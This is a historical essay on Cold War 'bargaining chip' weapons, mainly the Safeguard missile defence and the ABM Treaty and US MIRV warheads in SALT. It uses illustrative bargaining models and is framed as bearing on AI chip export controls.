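# Bargaining-chip weapons in Cold War arms control and what they suggest about chip export controls

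## What a bargaining chip is and when one can be traded

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons, and from 1969 they negotiated over limits on them. US governments usually came to the talks with new weapons programs under way, and several times they asked Congress to fund a program on the grounds that the Soviets would give something up to stop it. The usual name for such a program was a bargaining chip, and people now use the term for US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

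A bargaining chip is a capability or measure that a government builds or keeps at least partly so that it can give it up for a concession. Hardly any weapon in the record was meant only for trading. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, criticised the practice while the talks were still going on, and thought the phrase was more a label than a precise concept. He applied it to any force, old or new, that a government develops, fields or keeps to bargain with. In what he considered the crudest version, one side offers to give up an obsolete weapon if the other gives up a modern one.

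### The weapons and the talks

Most of the weapons in question were long-range missiles with nuclear warheads. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in a concrete silo, and can reach the other superpower. A submarine-launched ballistic missile can do the same from the sea. The other side knows where the silos are and can aim at them, but a submarine on patrol is very hard to find.

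That difference mattered because of the fear of a first strike, an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. If both countries can count on devastating retaliation with the weapons that survive such an attack, neither gains by going first. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains how strategists sorted weapons by whether they encouraged a first strike. They called large, accurate land-based missiles destabilizing because these can destroy one another in their silos, which gives a leader who expects to lose them a reason to fire early. They called missile submarines stabilizing. Maurer adds that some scholars doubt whether weapons divide so neatly.

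Missile defence could look like a threat because it might protect a country that struck first. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile. In a full attack, 900 missiles would still get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, only 100 remain for retaliation, and the interceptors could in principle stop them all. Real interceptors were much less reliable than this, but planners had to consider how the other side's might improve. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025) adds that the best way to beat a defence is to send more missiles at it, so neither side could easily accept a ceiling on missiles while the other remained free to build defences. The agreements of 1972 therefore dealt with both. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), they froze missile launchers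 at approximate parity and left both countries open to retaliation.

Parity means rough equality of forces, not a weapon-for-weapon match. The United States, for example, offset heavier Soviet warheads with smaller, more accurate ones. A country's distance from parity, and whether it was gaining or losing ground, strongly influenced which agreements it would sign. Cooper's best example is a freeze on both arsenals at their existing levels. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze, and the Soviets, who were behind but catching up, refused. By the early 1980s the Soviets favoured a freeze, and President Ronald Reagan opposed it because he thought they were ahead and was trying to close the gap.

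These are the main talks and treaties:

- **November 1969:** the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open.
- **1972:** the two governments sign SALT I. It consists of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allows each side two missile-defence sites, and an Interim Agreement that freezes the number of ICBM and submarine missile launchers.
- **1974:** a protocol reduces the allowance to one defence site each.
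- **1978–79:** talks on anti-satellite weapons end without an agreement.
- **June 1979:** the two governments sign SALT II, with equal ceilings that also cover bombers. It never enters into force, though both sides observe its limits until 1986.
- **December 1979:** the NATO allies decide to deploy new US missiles in Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer Moscow talks about limiting them.
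- **1981–82:** talks open on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and then on strategic arms reductions (START). Soviet negotiators leave both in late 1983, when the new US missiles arrive, and return in March 1985.
- **December 1987:** the INF Treaty bans both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
- **July 1991:** START limits each side to 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers.
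- **January 1993:** START II would ban land-based missiles that carry several warheads. It never enters into force.

### Where chips came from and how they ended

Governments acquired bargaining chips in different ways, and a chip's origin affects how hard it is to give up. A government can start a program in order to trade it, but clear examples are scarce. The closest that Hayes offers are some research programs in the US defence budget for fiscal 1975. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger presented them as hedges against the uncertain outcome of SALT II, so even these had a use if the talks failed.

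Governments far more often want a weapon for military reasons and start to describe it as leverage later, when support at home is weak. One example is Safeguard, the missile-defence system that President Richard Nixon proposed in 1969. The Nixon administration was making the bargaining-chip argument in 1970, a year after the Senate came within one vote of stopping the program (Woolf 2020, *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*). The Reagan administration later defended the MX, a large ICBM, in the same way.

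A government may also continue a policy only because talks are under way. Nixon and his chief diplomat, Henry Kissinger, argued against withdrawing US troops from Europe, saying the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would then have no reason to negotiate mutual cuts. Hayes objected that this argument avoided the question of whether the troops were useful there.

The owner of a bargaining chip may do one of four things with it. It may trade the chip away, as the United States did when it destroyed its new missiles in Europe under the INF Treaty and the Soviets destroyed theirs. It may accept a cap and keep part of the program, as both sides did with missile defences in 1972. It may keep the weapon because the talks fail or because the agreement doesn't cover it, as when START did not restrain the MX. Or it may give up or delay a capability without getting anything from the rival, which is unreciprocated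 restraint. President Jimmy Carter did this in 1977 when he cancelled the B-1 bomber, which Reagan later revived.

Bargaining-chip weapons were rarely traded away, at least in the 1970s. *The bargaining chip theory*, a December 1982 opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor by someone who had been involved in the negotiations, claims that supporters had at some point called virtually every strategic program of the SALT decade a bargaining chip, and that the United States deployed all of them in quantity except missile defences. The piece was arguing against funding the MX missile, and the INF Treaty was a second exception five years later. But *Arms Control in the Cold War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2009), written with hindsight by the former US arms control diplomat Avis Bohlen, takes a similar view of the period before Gorbachev, concluding that neither side gave up a weapon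 it really wanted.

### When a trade is possible: an illustration

A small model shows why trades might be rare. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Let V be the weapon's value to its owner, counting both its military use and the political trouble of dropping it. Let C be the harm to the rival if the owner went ahead, counting lost security and the money spent on a response. The owner will refuse any concession worth less than V, and the rival will refuse to make one that would harm it more than C. A trade is therefore possible only for a concession valued between V and C.

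If V = 40 and C = 100, any price between 40 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and at a price of 70 each gains 30. Haggling over a used car has the same structure. The buyer has a top price, the salesperson has a lowest price, and each would like to know the other's. *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, an article from the US Army War College, uses this comparison to explain bargaining between states.

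Now suppose the program gains political support at home. An armed service plans around the weapon, contractors hire people to build it, and members of Congress have the factories in their districts. V rises to 110, although the weapon itself has not changed. The rival still loses only 100 from the weapon and will concede no more than that to remove it, so no trade is acceptable to both sides any longer.

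The calculation assumes that a concession is worth as much to the side that receives it as to the side that makes it. If the two sides value it differently, a deal is sometimes still possible. Even with V at 110, a deal could work if Moscow gave up something worth 90 to itself and 120 to Washington. Hayes thought this was partly true of the 1972 bargain. The Soviets agreed to stop adding missiles when, as it later appeared, they cared more about testing a new generation of missiles than about building more of the old ones.

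The model also applies to caps. Suppose a program has two sites, each of which harms the rival by 50. The first is worth 60 to its owner and the second is worth 20. Trading away both sites creates a joint gain of 20 (100 less 80), while trading away only the second creates a gain of 30 (50 less 20). The better bargain is therefore a cap that lets the owner keep the first site.

The rival often has good reason to doubt that the weapon will appear even without a deal, because the owner's legislature may cancel the program. Let q be the probability that the program would survive without a deal. The rival then expects to lose q times C, and will concede at most that much. With C = 100 and q = 0.5, this ceiling falls from 100 to 50, so an owner who insists on at least 40 can only get a deal between 40 and 50. With q = 0.3, the ceiling is 30 and that owner gets no deal.

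An owner who shares the rival's doubt about a program's survival should accept less for it. If the program has only a 30% chance of surviving, the owner gives up only 0.3 × 40 = 12 by trading it, so a concession worth between 12 and 30 is still acceptable to both sides. The deal fails when the owner thinks the program much more likely to survive than the rival does. Hayes's account of the Washington Naval Conference of 1922 seems to describe a trade of a doubtful program. The United States gave up a shipbuilding program that Congress was very unlikely to fund at anything like its original level. Britain, short of money and afraid of a naval race, made concessions in return, but they consisted largely of scrapping ships that new technology had already made obsolete. Woolf suspects that similar doubt weakened Safeguard as a bargaining chip, because Soviet leaders probably knew its support in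 Congress was thin and may have valued it less as a result.

If q falls to zero, the rival concedes nothing. Cooper concludes that restraint should come at the end of a negotiation. He criticises a proposal by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, under which Washington would first renounce new tactical nuclear weapons and withdraw the ones it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate with Moscow about the rest. He thinks Moscow would by then have no reason to negotiate. Hayes, by contrast, wanted the United States to make modest cuts in public and challenge the Soviets to match them, because he expected public pressure to achieve what chips had not. The model supports Cooper's view, but partly because it leaves out public opinion and trust, which Hayes was relying on.

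Woolf points out that the weaker side in a negotiation can expand its own forces instead of making concessions. C should therefore be the cost that remains after the rival's cheapest response. If Moscow can offset a weapon for 30, it will not concede something worth 100 to be rid of it. V and C also change during negotiations. Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, warned that price theory and game theory offer at best broad generalizations about political negotiation. As their title suggests, they thought of negotiation as something that changes what each side wants.

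### The credibility problem

To trade a bargaining chip, the owner has to convince the rival that it will build the weapon if there is no deal and stop if there is one. In Woolf's view, Safeguard could not both prove that Washington was committed to missile defence and be something Washington was ready to give up. That is perhaps a little too strict, because "we will build this unless you agree to limits" is a coherent position. It is called the dual-track approach, which means going ahead with a weapon while offering to limit or cancel it by agreement. The position is hard to hold for several years because voters, generals and allies each want to hear only one half of it.

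Public debate at home makes this harder. Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, both former chief US negotiators at SALT, observed that a weapon the country needs does not have to be justified as a bargaining chip. So an official who uses that justification in Congress comes close to admitting that the military case is weak, and Moscow can read the debates. The argument may therefore win a vote but lower the rival's estimate of q.

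A government can make its commitment to a weapon more convincing by tying its own hands. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling separates two ways of fooling an opponent. One is to lie about the facts, like a buyer who misstates his income. The other is to tie one's own hands, which can work even on an opponent who knows all the facts. For example, a buyer who has visibly made it impossible for himself to pay more may get the lower price. A government can tie its hands by promising a weapon to its allies or its armed forces, but such a promise can also make the weapon too hard to trade away.

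Hayes described how an owner becomes unwilling to trade a bargaining chip. No sensible opponent makes concessions to remove a weapon it does not take seriously, so the owner has to push research and testing forward, argue publicly that the weapon is necessary, and show no hesitation. If the weapon is old, the owner has to find new uses for it. Along the way, the owner spends money and completes stages of the program, officers and officials come to depend on it for their careers, and people outside government come to think it important. Entrenchment is this process, in which a program gains defenders and uses that make its owner unwilling to trade it.

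In the model, the effort to raise q also raises V. Suppose a program starts with V = 40 and q = 0.5, so the rival will concede at most 50. A vigorous campaign raises q to 0.9 and V to 70. The two sides can now agree on a concession worth between 70 and 90, which is a much better deal for the owner. If the campaign continues until V reaches 110, the rival will still concede at most 100, which is too little for the owner to give up the weapon.

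## Safeguard and the ABM Treaty, 1967–1974

Safeguard never became too entrenched for Washington to trade away, but its weak support in Congress was a problem for US negotiators. They spent two years seeking Soviet concessions in return for limits on a missile defence that the Senate had almost stopped and that Nixon's staff doubted Congress would fund in full.

### From defending cities to defending missiles

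US planners originally wanted to protect the whole country from a Soviet attack, but the cost was high and the technology wasn't good enough. In 1967, as Woolf recounts, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a thinner system to protect US cities from Chinese missiles. Nixon redesigned the program in the spring of 1969, renamed it Safeguard, and gave priority to defending US missile and bomber bases against the Soviets. David Cooper notes that the new version was cheaper, which helped in Congress, and that it mattered more to the balance with Moscow because the bases held the forces that would retaliate.

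The equipment stayed much the same. A large long-range radar would detect incoming warheads, and another radar close to the interceptors would track the warheads and guide the interceptors to them. There were two types of interceptor, both nuclear-armed. Spartan had a range of several hundred miles and would explode above the atmosphere. Sprint was smaller and much faster, and would use the last seconds before impact to go after whatever Spartan had missed. By then the air would have slowed any light decoys, so the radar could tell them from real warheads. An attacker could beat the system by outnumbering the interceptors or by destroying the radars.

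Nixon planned 12 Safeguard sites. The first two, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, would each protect a field of Minuteman missiles, the main US ICBM. Later sites would protect cities from a small Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch. The Defense Department estimated that the first phase would cost $5.6 billion and the full system $11.7 billion, excluding the Atomic Energy Commission's costs, according to *HAK FY71 Safeguard Decision* (1970), a White House paper on the fiscal 1971 budget.

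Accounts differ on how far Nixon wanted Safeguard for its own sake. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the defence official Paul Nitze, Safeguard's main purpose from the start was to give US negotiators leverage. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified US records with commentary, agrees that Nixon and Kissinger saw it as a bargaining chip, but thinks they also wanted a limited defence. One of his documents supports this. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that banning missile defences was probably not in the US interest, because a ban would make it easier for the Soviets to retaliate after a US first strike. So at that point he did not see trading away missile defences entirely as a good outcome, even in principle.

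### The Senate votes of 1969 and 1970

In 1969 the Senate fought over $759.1 million for the first steps of Safeguard deployment, part of a military bill of more than $20 billion. In June, after the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved deployment by 10 votes to 7, the Canadian ambassador in Washington told Ottawa to expect a floor vote of about 51–49, according to his report in the University of Toronto's collection of declassified documents. The Soviet embassy could presumably have made the same forecast.

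Safeguard's opponents disagreed about whether to fund research. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart would fund research but not deployment. Edmund Muskie, who supported them, argued in the Congressional Record that scientists might well develop an effective defence eventually, and that the danger was deploying one too early. Margaret Chase Smith opposed any money for Safeguard, even for research.

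According to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, the Cooper–Hart group feared it would lose and persuaded Smith to offer a compromise. Her new amendment would stop all work on Safeguard but allow research on other kinds of missile defence. It failed on a 50–50 vote because it needed a majority. Woolf and Burr both credit Vice President Spiro Agnew with saving the program by breaking the tie, but his vote only changed the count to 50–51.

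The table lists the main attempts to stop or limit the program. A vote "for" is a vote against the administration. The tallies come from Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, except the last, which comes from NZPA-Reuter's August 1970 wire report *Nixon Wins*.

| Date | What the amendment would have done | For–against | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Cooper: no construction money for missile defence before July 1969 | 34–52 | Voteview, vote 469 |
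| 6 August 1969 | Smith: no money for Safeguard, including research | 11–89 | Voteview, vote 53 |
| 6 August 1969 | Smith: no money for Safeguard, but research on other systems allowed | 50–50 (50–51 with Agnew) | Voteview, vote 54 |
| 6 August 1969 | Cooper–Hart: research but no deployment | 49–51 | Voteview, vote 55 |
| 7 August 1969 | McIntyre: go ahead, but buy no operational missiles | 27–70 | Voteview, vote 56 |
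| 15 December 1969 | Smith: strike Safeguard from the appropriations bill | 36–49 | Voteview, vote 211 |
| 12 August 1970 | Hughes: no more money for the first two sites | 33–62 | Voteview, vote 482 |
| 12 August 1970 | Cooper: strike $322.2 million for additional sites | 47–52 | Voteview, vote 483 |
| August 1970 | Block a third and fourth site without cutting the money | 45–53 | NZPA-Reuter |

By 1970 the first two Safeguard sites were fairly safe from cancellation, and the close votes in Congress were about expansion. This mattered for the arms talks because two sites around missile silos did not threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate against US cities. A nationwide system might have, but it was the part of the program Congress was least willing to fund.

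In 1970 the administration turned to the bargaining-chip argument to justify these new sites. Woolf describes a debate in which some members of Congress thought research money would be enough to bargain with, while others replied that without a commitment to deploy, the United States would have nothing to trade for limits on Soviet defences. The second view won. Nixon and Kissinger also had to reassure people who wanted an agreement, so they stressed that the second phase would be compatible with any deal, as Tal describes in *SALT begins*.

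Senator Bob Dole made an unusual version of the argument in August 1970. He pointed out that the Senate had approved the first two sites only narrowly, and that Nixon had still asked for more a year later. He argued that this showed Moscow the president would take political risks to defend the country, and made the system "a bargaining chip of the greatest importance". The argument has some merit, since a commitment made without risk proves little. But Nixon's request was evidence of his resolve, and the Soviets also had to judge whether he would get the money.

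### From capital-only to two sites each

In January 1970, two months into the SALT talks, Kissinger told Nixon in a memo that the Soviets seemed concerned about Safeguard and would most likely prefer a limited defence against third countries. Nixon was more certain, and wrote on the memo that they would insist on this.

One option the US delegation offered in April 1970 would have let each side defend only its capital. The Soviets could have kept their existing system around Moscow, while the Americans would have had to give up the two sites they were building and start a new one around Washington, which Congress had shown little interest in funding. It is unclear why the White House made this offer. Burr suspects that Kissinger expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped him ask Congress for more Safeguard sites.

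The Soviets liked the idea of limiting missile defences to the capitals. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff, then worried that the news would leak and damage Safeguard in the Senate. In August the United States also proposed a ban on all missile defences, hoping to interest Moscow in a wider agreement, but the Soviets again said they preferred the capital-only limit. So while senators were voting that month to expand Safeguard as a bargaining chip, the United States had two offers pending that would have ended it in the form they were voting for.

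The talks then stalled over offensive weapons, partly because the two sides could not agree whether to count US nuclear aircraft in Europe. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed to settle missile defences first and leave offensive limits for later. Nixon and Kissinger refused because the Soviets were quickly adding ICBMs and the United States was not. They wanted linkage, meaning that agreement on defences would depend on agreement on offensive weapons. Garrity and Mahan explain in *Nixon and Arms Control* that the two men thought Safeguard gave them the leverage to get a limit on Soviet ICBMs.

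Their own staff was less confident. In January 1971 Sonnenfeldt and a colleague wrote that Congress was highly unlikely to fund a defence of the whole country and might kill Safeguard. They also cited an estimate that, against the worst Soviet threat projected for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence. They still wanted to continue the program as a bargaining chip, but they assumed that any agreement would include the capital-only option. They saw an advantage in that, because it would give the White House a respectable reason to abandon the four-site plan.

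By this time Kissinger was negotiating with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, without telling the secretaries of state and defense. On 9 January he offered to accept a separate agreement on missile defence if the Soviets would freeze new ICBM construction while the two sides worked on a fuller agreement on offensive weapons. In February Dobrynin reported that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, accepted this in principle, though it still preferred an agreement on defences alone.

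Meanwhile the official US position hardened. In March Nixon told the delegation to propose that the United States have four sites defending missiles and the Soviets one site at Moscow, though he knew his negotiators considered this hopeless. He said he wanted the SALT position to match the budget request, since senators who supported Safeguard might turn against the talks if the delegation offered to give up sites they had just voted for. He also hoped the Soviets would worry about Safeguard growing into a nationwide defence. A year earlier the administration had justified the sites to the Senate as necessary for the talks, but now it was using the budget request to justify its negotiating position.

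The Soviet delegates questioned the offer with good humour and asked why the Americans would not stick with the capital-only proposal. In the private channel, however, the Soviet side accepted the basic terms in late April, and in May it dropped its demand that Kissinger treat capital-only as already settled. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit missile defences and, "together with concluding" it, would agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons.

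This understanding was loose. Kissinger had tried to get the word "simultaneously" into the Soviet premier's private letter but settled for Dobrynin's assurance. Within days the Soviet delegation was arguing that the two sides should finish the missile-defence agreement before discussing the freeze. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin and told Kenneth Rush, the US ambassador to West Germany, to slow the talks on the status of Berlin until Moscow was more cooperative on SALT.

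Negotiators took another year to settle the number of sites. In July the Americans proposed that each side defend either its capital or three missile fields, and a few weeks later they reduced the three to two. In August Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, asked Kissinger about other arrangements. According to Burr's summary of the record, Kissinger admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He insisted on them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on the Soviets. He also said he could not understand how the United States had come to accept a capital-only limit. In September Moscow proposed that each side have one site at its capital and one at a missile field, and the treaty adopted that arrangement.

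### The treaty and the end of Grand Forks

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers each, and banned any defence of its whole territory. Moscow had suggested the explicit ban, and Washington readily accepted it.

Much of the treaty was meant to keep either side from getting around its limits. It restricted large radars and barred upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to intercept ballistic missiles. It also banned the development and testing of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed restrictions on future technology, and Kissinger wanted to postpone the question because he thought such systems would not matter until the 1980s. Gerard Smith, who led the U.S. delegation, appealed directly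 to Nixon, who agreed in August 1971 to seek the ban. Each side would use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and a joint commission would handle disputes.

The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 on 3 August 1972, almost exactly three years after the tie on Safeguard. By then Kissinger was telling members of Congress that limits on defences would reduce the pressure to build more offensive missiles. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which appear to be the administration's talking points, also offered supporters of missile defence the reassurance that the United States could withdraw from the treaty if the Soviet threat grew, and that in the meantime it had gained time to develop a better way of protecting its silos.

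Neither country wanted both of the sites the treaty allowed. The Soviets were not interested in defending a missile field, and Congress would not pay for a site at Washington. Nixon and Brezhnev therefore signed a protocol at the 1974 Moscow summit that limited each country to one site, whose location it could change once. The Soviets kept Moscow, where a defence still operates. The Americans kept Grand Forks but soon closed it because it was not worth the cost. Woolf dates its short operating life to 1974, but the more usual dates are October 1975 for full operation and early 1976 for the shutdown, after Congress had decided to stop paying for it.

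### Did Safeguard buy the treaty?

By December 1970 Moscow was offering to limit missile defences without any limit on offensive weapons, so Washington needed no bargaining chip to get Soviet consent to a missile-defence treaty. It wanted a freeze on Soviet missiles. Safeguard may have made the Soviets interested in limiting defences, and they may have accepted the freeze in order to stop Safeguard, but these are separate claims and the evidence for them differs.

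David Cooper argues, mainly from the timing, that American weapons programs changed the Soviet position on missile defence. In 1967 the Soviets would not discuss limits. The United States then went ahead with both missile defences and MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile and could overwhelm a defence. Less than five years later, Moscow signed the ABM Treaty. The change of leadership that others use to explain Soviet concessions in the 1980s can't explain this one. The events of summer 1968 also fit his argument, though he doesn't mention them. The Senate refused to delay money for Sentinel, and the next month President Johnson announced that the two countries had agreed to talks.

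By 1972, however, the Soviets had also largely caught up in offensive missiles. Cooper himself attributes their refusal of Johnson's proposed freeze to their earlier lag, so catching up may explain much of their later acceptance, with or without Safeguard.

Woolf argues that the Soviets may have had their own reasons to limit missile defences, because they doubted the systems were affordable or would work. American files from the time give this some support. In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that Moscow had significantly scaled back plans for its own system, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust it. Burr adds that Kissinger did not realise at the time that the Soviets were losing their long-standing enthusiasm for missile defence. These are American judgements about Soviet thinking, though, and a government can doubt its own defences while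 fearing that a richer rival will do better. The Soviet proposal to ban nationwide defences suggests that Moscow cared about where Safeguard might lead.

The claim about the freeze looks somewhat stronger. The Soviets wanted an agreement on defences alone, Nixon and Kissinger refused to sign one, and Moscow gave way. It would seem to have had little reason to do so if it expected Congress to stop Safeguard without a Soviet concession. This counts against Woolf's argument that thin Senate support had lowered the program's bargaining value, although the program could still have had some value. Nitze, who observed the Soviet delegation firsthand, agreed with her that the Soviets followed American politics closely and adjusted their tactics to it.

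Safeguard was not the only pressure on Moscow. The Soviets wanted an agreement on Berlin, which Kissinger deliberately delayed. He also believed that the secret US approach to China had given him more room to bargain. And the freeze did not constrain the Soviets very much. It limited the number of missiles for five years but allowed better ones, and by 1975 the Soviets were deploying the SS-18, a more capable successor to the heavy ICBM that had worried Nixon most.

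The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* reports that Rush, by then deputy secretary of defense, called the Safeguard missile-defence system a "catalyst" for the agreements after visiting its North Dakota site in September 1972. That seems about right for the missile freeze but too strong for the ABM Treaty. Moscow already wanted an agreement on defences, and Safeguard probably helped Washington attach a modest limit on missiles to it.

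Safeguard could not serve as a bargaining chip a second time. Nitze had warned before the talks began that a temporary deal would use up the leverage, because Congress would lose interest in Safeguard once there was an agreement and Moscow would then have no reason to reduce its heavy missiles in a second round. He therefore wanted to negotiate limits and reductions together. By the time SALT II began in late 1972, the ABM Treaty had capped American defences at a level higher than Congress was willing to pay for, and little of Safeguard was left to offer.

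## MIRV: the warheads that were not traded, 1968–1974

While the Nixon administration was asking Congress to fund Safeguard as a bargaining chip, it was also finishing a weapon it did not intend to trade. The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) allowed each warhead on a missile to go to a different target. MIRV may have been the better bargaining chip. Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) quotes a November 1969 letter in which Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests was the "only thing the Soviets might think an adequate quid pro quo" for halting their missile buildup.

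### How one missile attacks several silos

An ordinary ballistic missile's engines push a single warhead to the right speed in the right direction, and the warhead coasts the rest of the way. A MIRVed missile has an extra stage, called the bus, that carries several warheads after the main engines burn out. The bus turns, changes its speed slightly and releases a warhead on a path to the first target, then adjusts again and releases the next. The warheads can hit targets many miles apart. The Soviets were developing a simpler system whose warheads fell in a cluster around a single target.

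The first American ICBM with MIRVs, Minuteman III, carried three warheads. *Preponderance Lost*, another chapter of the Nitze biography, explains that planners wanted them to overwhelm any missile defence the Soviets might field. But the warheads also allowed one missile to attack three silos.

Suppose every silo holds one missile and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it attacks. A missile with one warhead destroys 0.8 enemy missiles on average, so the attacker uses more missiles than it destroys. A missile with three warheads aimed at three silos destroys 2.4 on average. If the missiles in those silos also carry three warheads each, the attacker has used three warheads to destroy about seven.

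The effect is clearer with whole forces. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets, which raises the chance of destroying it to 96%. With one warhead per missile, the attacker can target only 50 silos. It destroys 48 missiles and has none left, while the other side has 52. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can target all 100 silos using 67 missiles, and it destroys 96. It has 33 missiles left with 99 warheads, while the other side has four missiles with 12.

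In the second case each side has a strong reason to fire first in a crisis. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, called MIRVs in silos a "good killer, but not a good survivor". The example assumes that warheads are accurate and that the victim doesn't launch its missiles before they are hit. It also leaves out submarines, which would survive and could retaliate. But it shows why the same number of missiles became more dangerous once they carried MIRVs.

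### From the first test to deployment, 1968–1970

President Johnson authorised the MIRV program in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. Two years later, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to speed the program up and said any test ban would need inspections on Soviet territory.

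The first MIRV flight test was on 16 August 1968. Within days Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson's plans for arms talks that autumn collapsed. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who later served on the SALT delegation, thought that Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, would otherwise have been prepared to propose a ban on both MIRVs and missile defences. The delegation's instructions didn't include such a proposal, but they left room for one by requiring it to refer to Washington any Soviet offer to halt MIRV testing.

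The tests continued under Nixon. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRVed Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more flights over the following year. A ban would be easiest to check before the tests finished, because satellites and radar could observe test flights, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. Time's *A Season for Reason*, published before the talks, made the same point and predicted that the Soviets would want to delay serious bargaining until they had caught up.

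In the spring of 1969, Smith proposed "Stop-Where-We-Are", a package that would have frozen the number of missile launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. His agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had estimated that by 1978 the Soviets could put up to eight warheads on each of their large SS-9 missiles. Four hundred SS-9s could then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every Minuteman silo, and Safeguard's few hundred interceptors would make little difference.

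The idea won some unlikely support. Sonnenfeldt, on Kissinger's staff, found it "intriguing", and Defense Secretary Laird agreed in June that a MIRV ban was in the US interest, though he had changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs replied that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon did not let Smith present the package to the Soviets. In October he told Kissinger that MIRV was the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line", and he refused to let the delegation explore Soviet views on it. The preliminary talks in Helsinki ended in December without either side raising the subject. Smith suspected that the Soviets were waiting for Congress to force the Americans to bring it up.

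Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, asked Nixon for a moratorium on MIRV testing in April 1969. He and John Sherman Cooper, the leading opponent of Safeguard deployment, later sponsored a resolution urging a freeze on testing and deploying new strategic weapons. On 9 April 1970, Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, put his party's support for it into the Congressional Record, stressing that the freeze had to be mutual. The Senate passed the resolution by 72 votes to 6, a tally Kieninger takes from Kissinger's memoirs. But the resolution only advised the president, and in August the Senate voted to expand Safeguard.

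Most histories date the first deployment to June 1970, when the Air Force began putting Minuteman III missiles into silos in North Dakota. MIRVed missiles went to sea on submarines the next year. Kieninger gives 1971/72 as the start of deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the Minuteman date. Either way, the United States had finished its main series of flight tests by the summer of 1970, a few months after the Senate vote.

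### The two offers of April 1970

The SALT talks reopened in Vienna a week after the Senate vote. Nixon had ordered officials to prepare four possible US positions, which Kissinger (1970) listed in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. Only one banned MIRVs. Kieninger says Kissinger chose one of the others, which combined strict limits on missile defences with freedom to deploy MIRVs. But the proposal that reached the Soviets included a MIRV ban, so it must have drawn on the option that banned them.

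The two governments proposed bans on different activities:

| | Flight testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Moscow had two reasons to refuse the American version. It did not accept foreign inspectors at its missile sites, and the ban would have greatly favored the United States. The Americans had already tested MIRVs and could have kept manufacturing them, ready to put on their missiles if the agreement broke down. The Soviets had not begun testing, so the ban would have prevented them from developing a MIRV they could trust.

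The inspection terms were also broader than a MIRV ban required. According to arms control scholar Michael Krepon in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Washington wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, restrict improvements to them, and have the Soviets dismantle early-warning radars. The Americans worried that the Soviets might secretly turn their air defences into missile defences.

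The Soviet version was just as hard for Washington to accept. Satellites could not see into factories, so the United States could not have reliably confirmed that production had stopped. Meanwhile, the Soviets would have been free to run the tests they still needed. US officials blamed Moscow for the failure on these grounds in briefing notes from May 1972, now declassified and held by the National Security Archive.

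Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, defended the production ban in Vienna on 27 April. The National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973) records that he denied that multiple warheads would strengthen deterrence. Submarines could also retaliate, he said, and with early warning the missiles might already have left their silos when the attack arrived. This was a fair answer to the claim that the United States needed MIRVs to survive a first strike, but a worrying one, because a government that launches on warning may launch in response to a false alarm.

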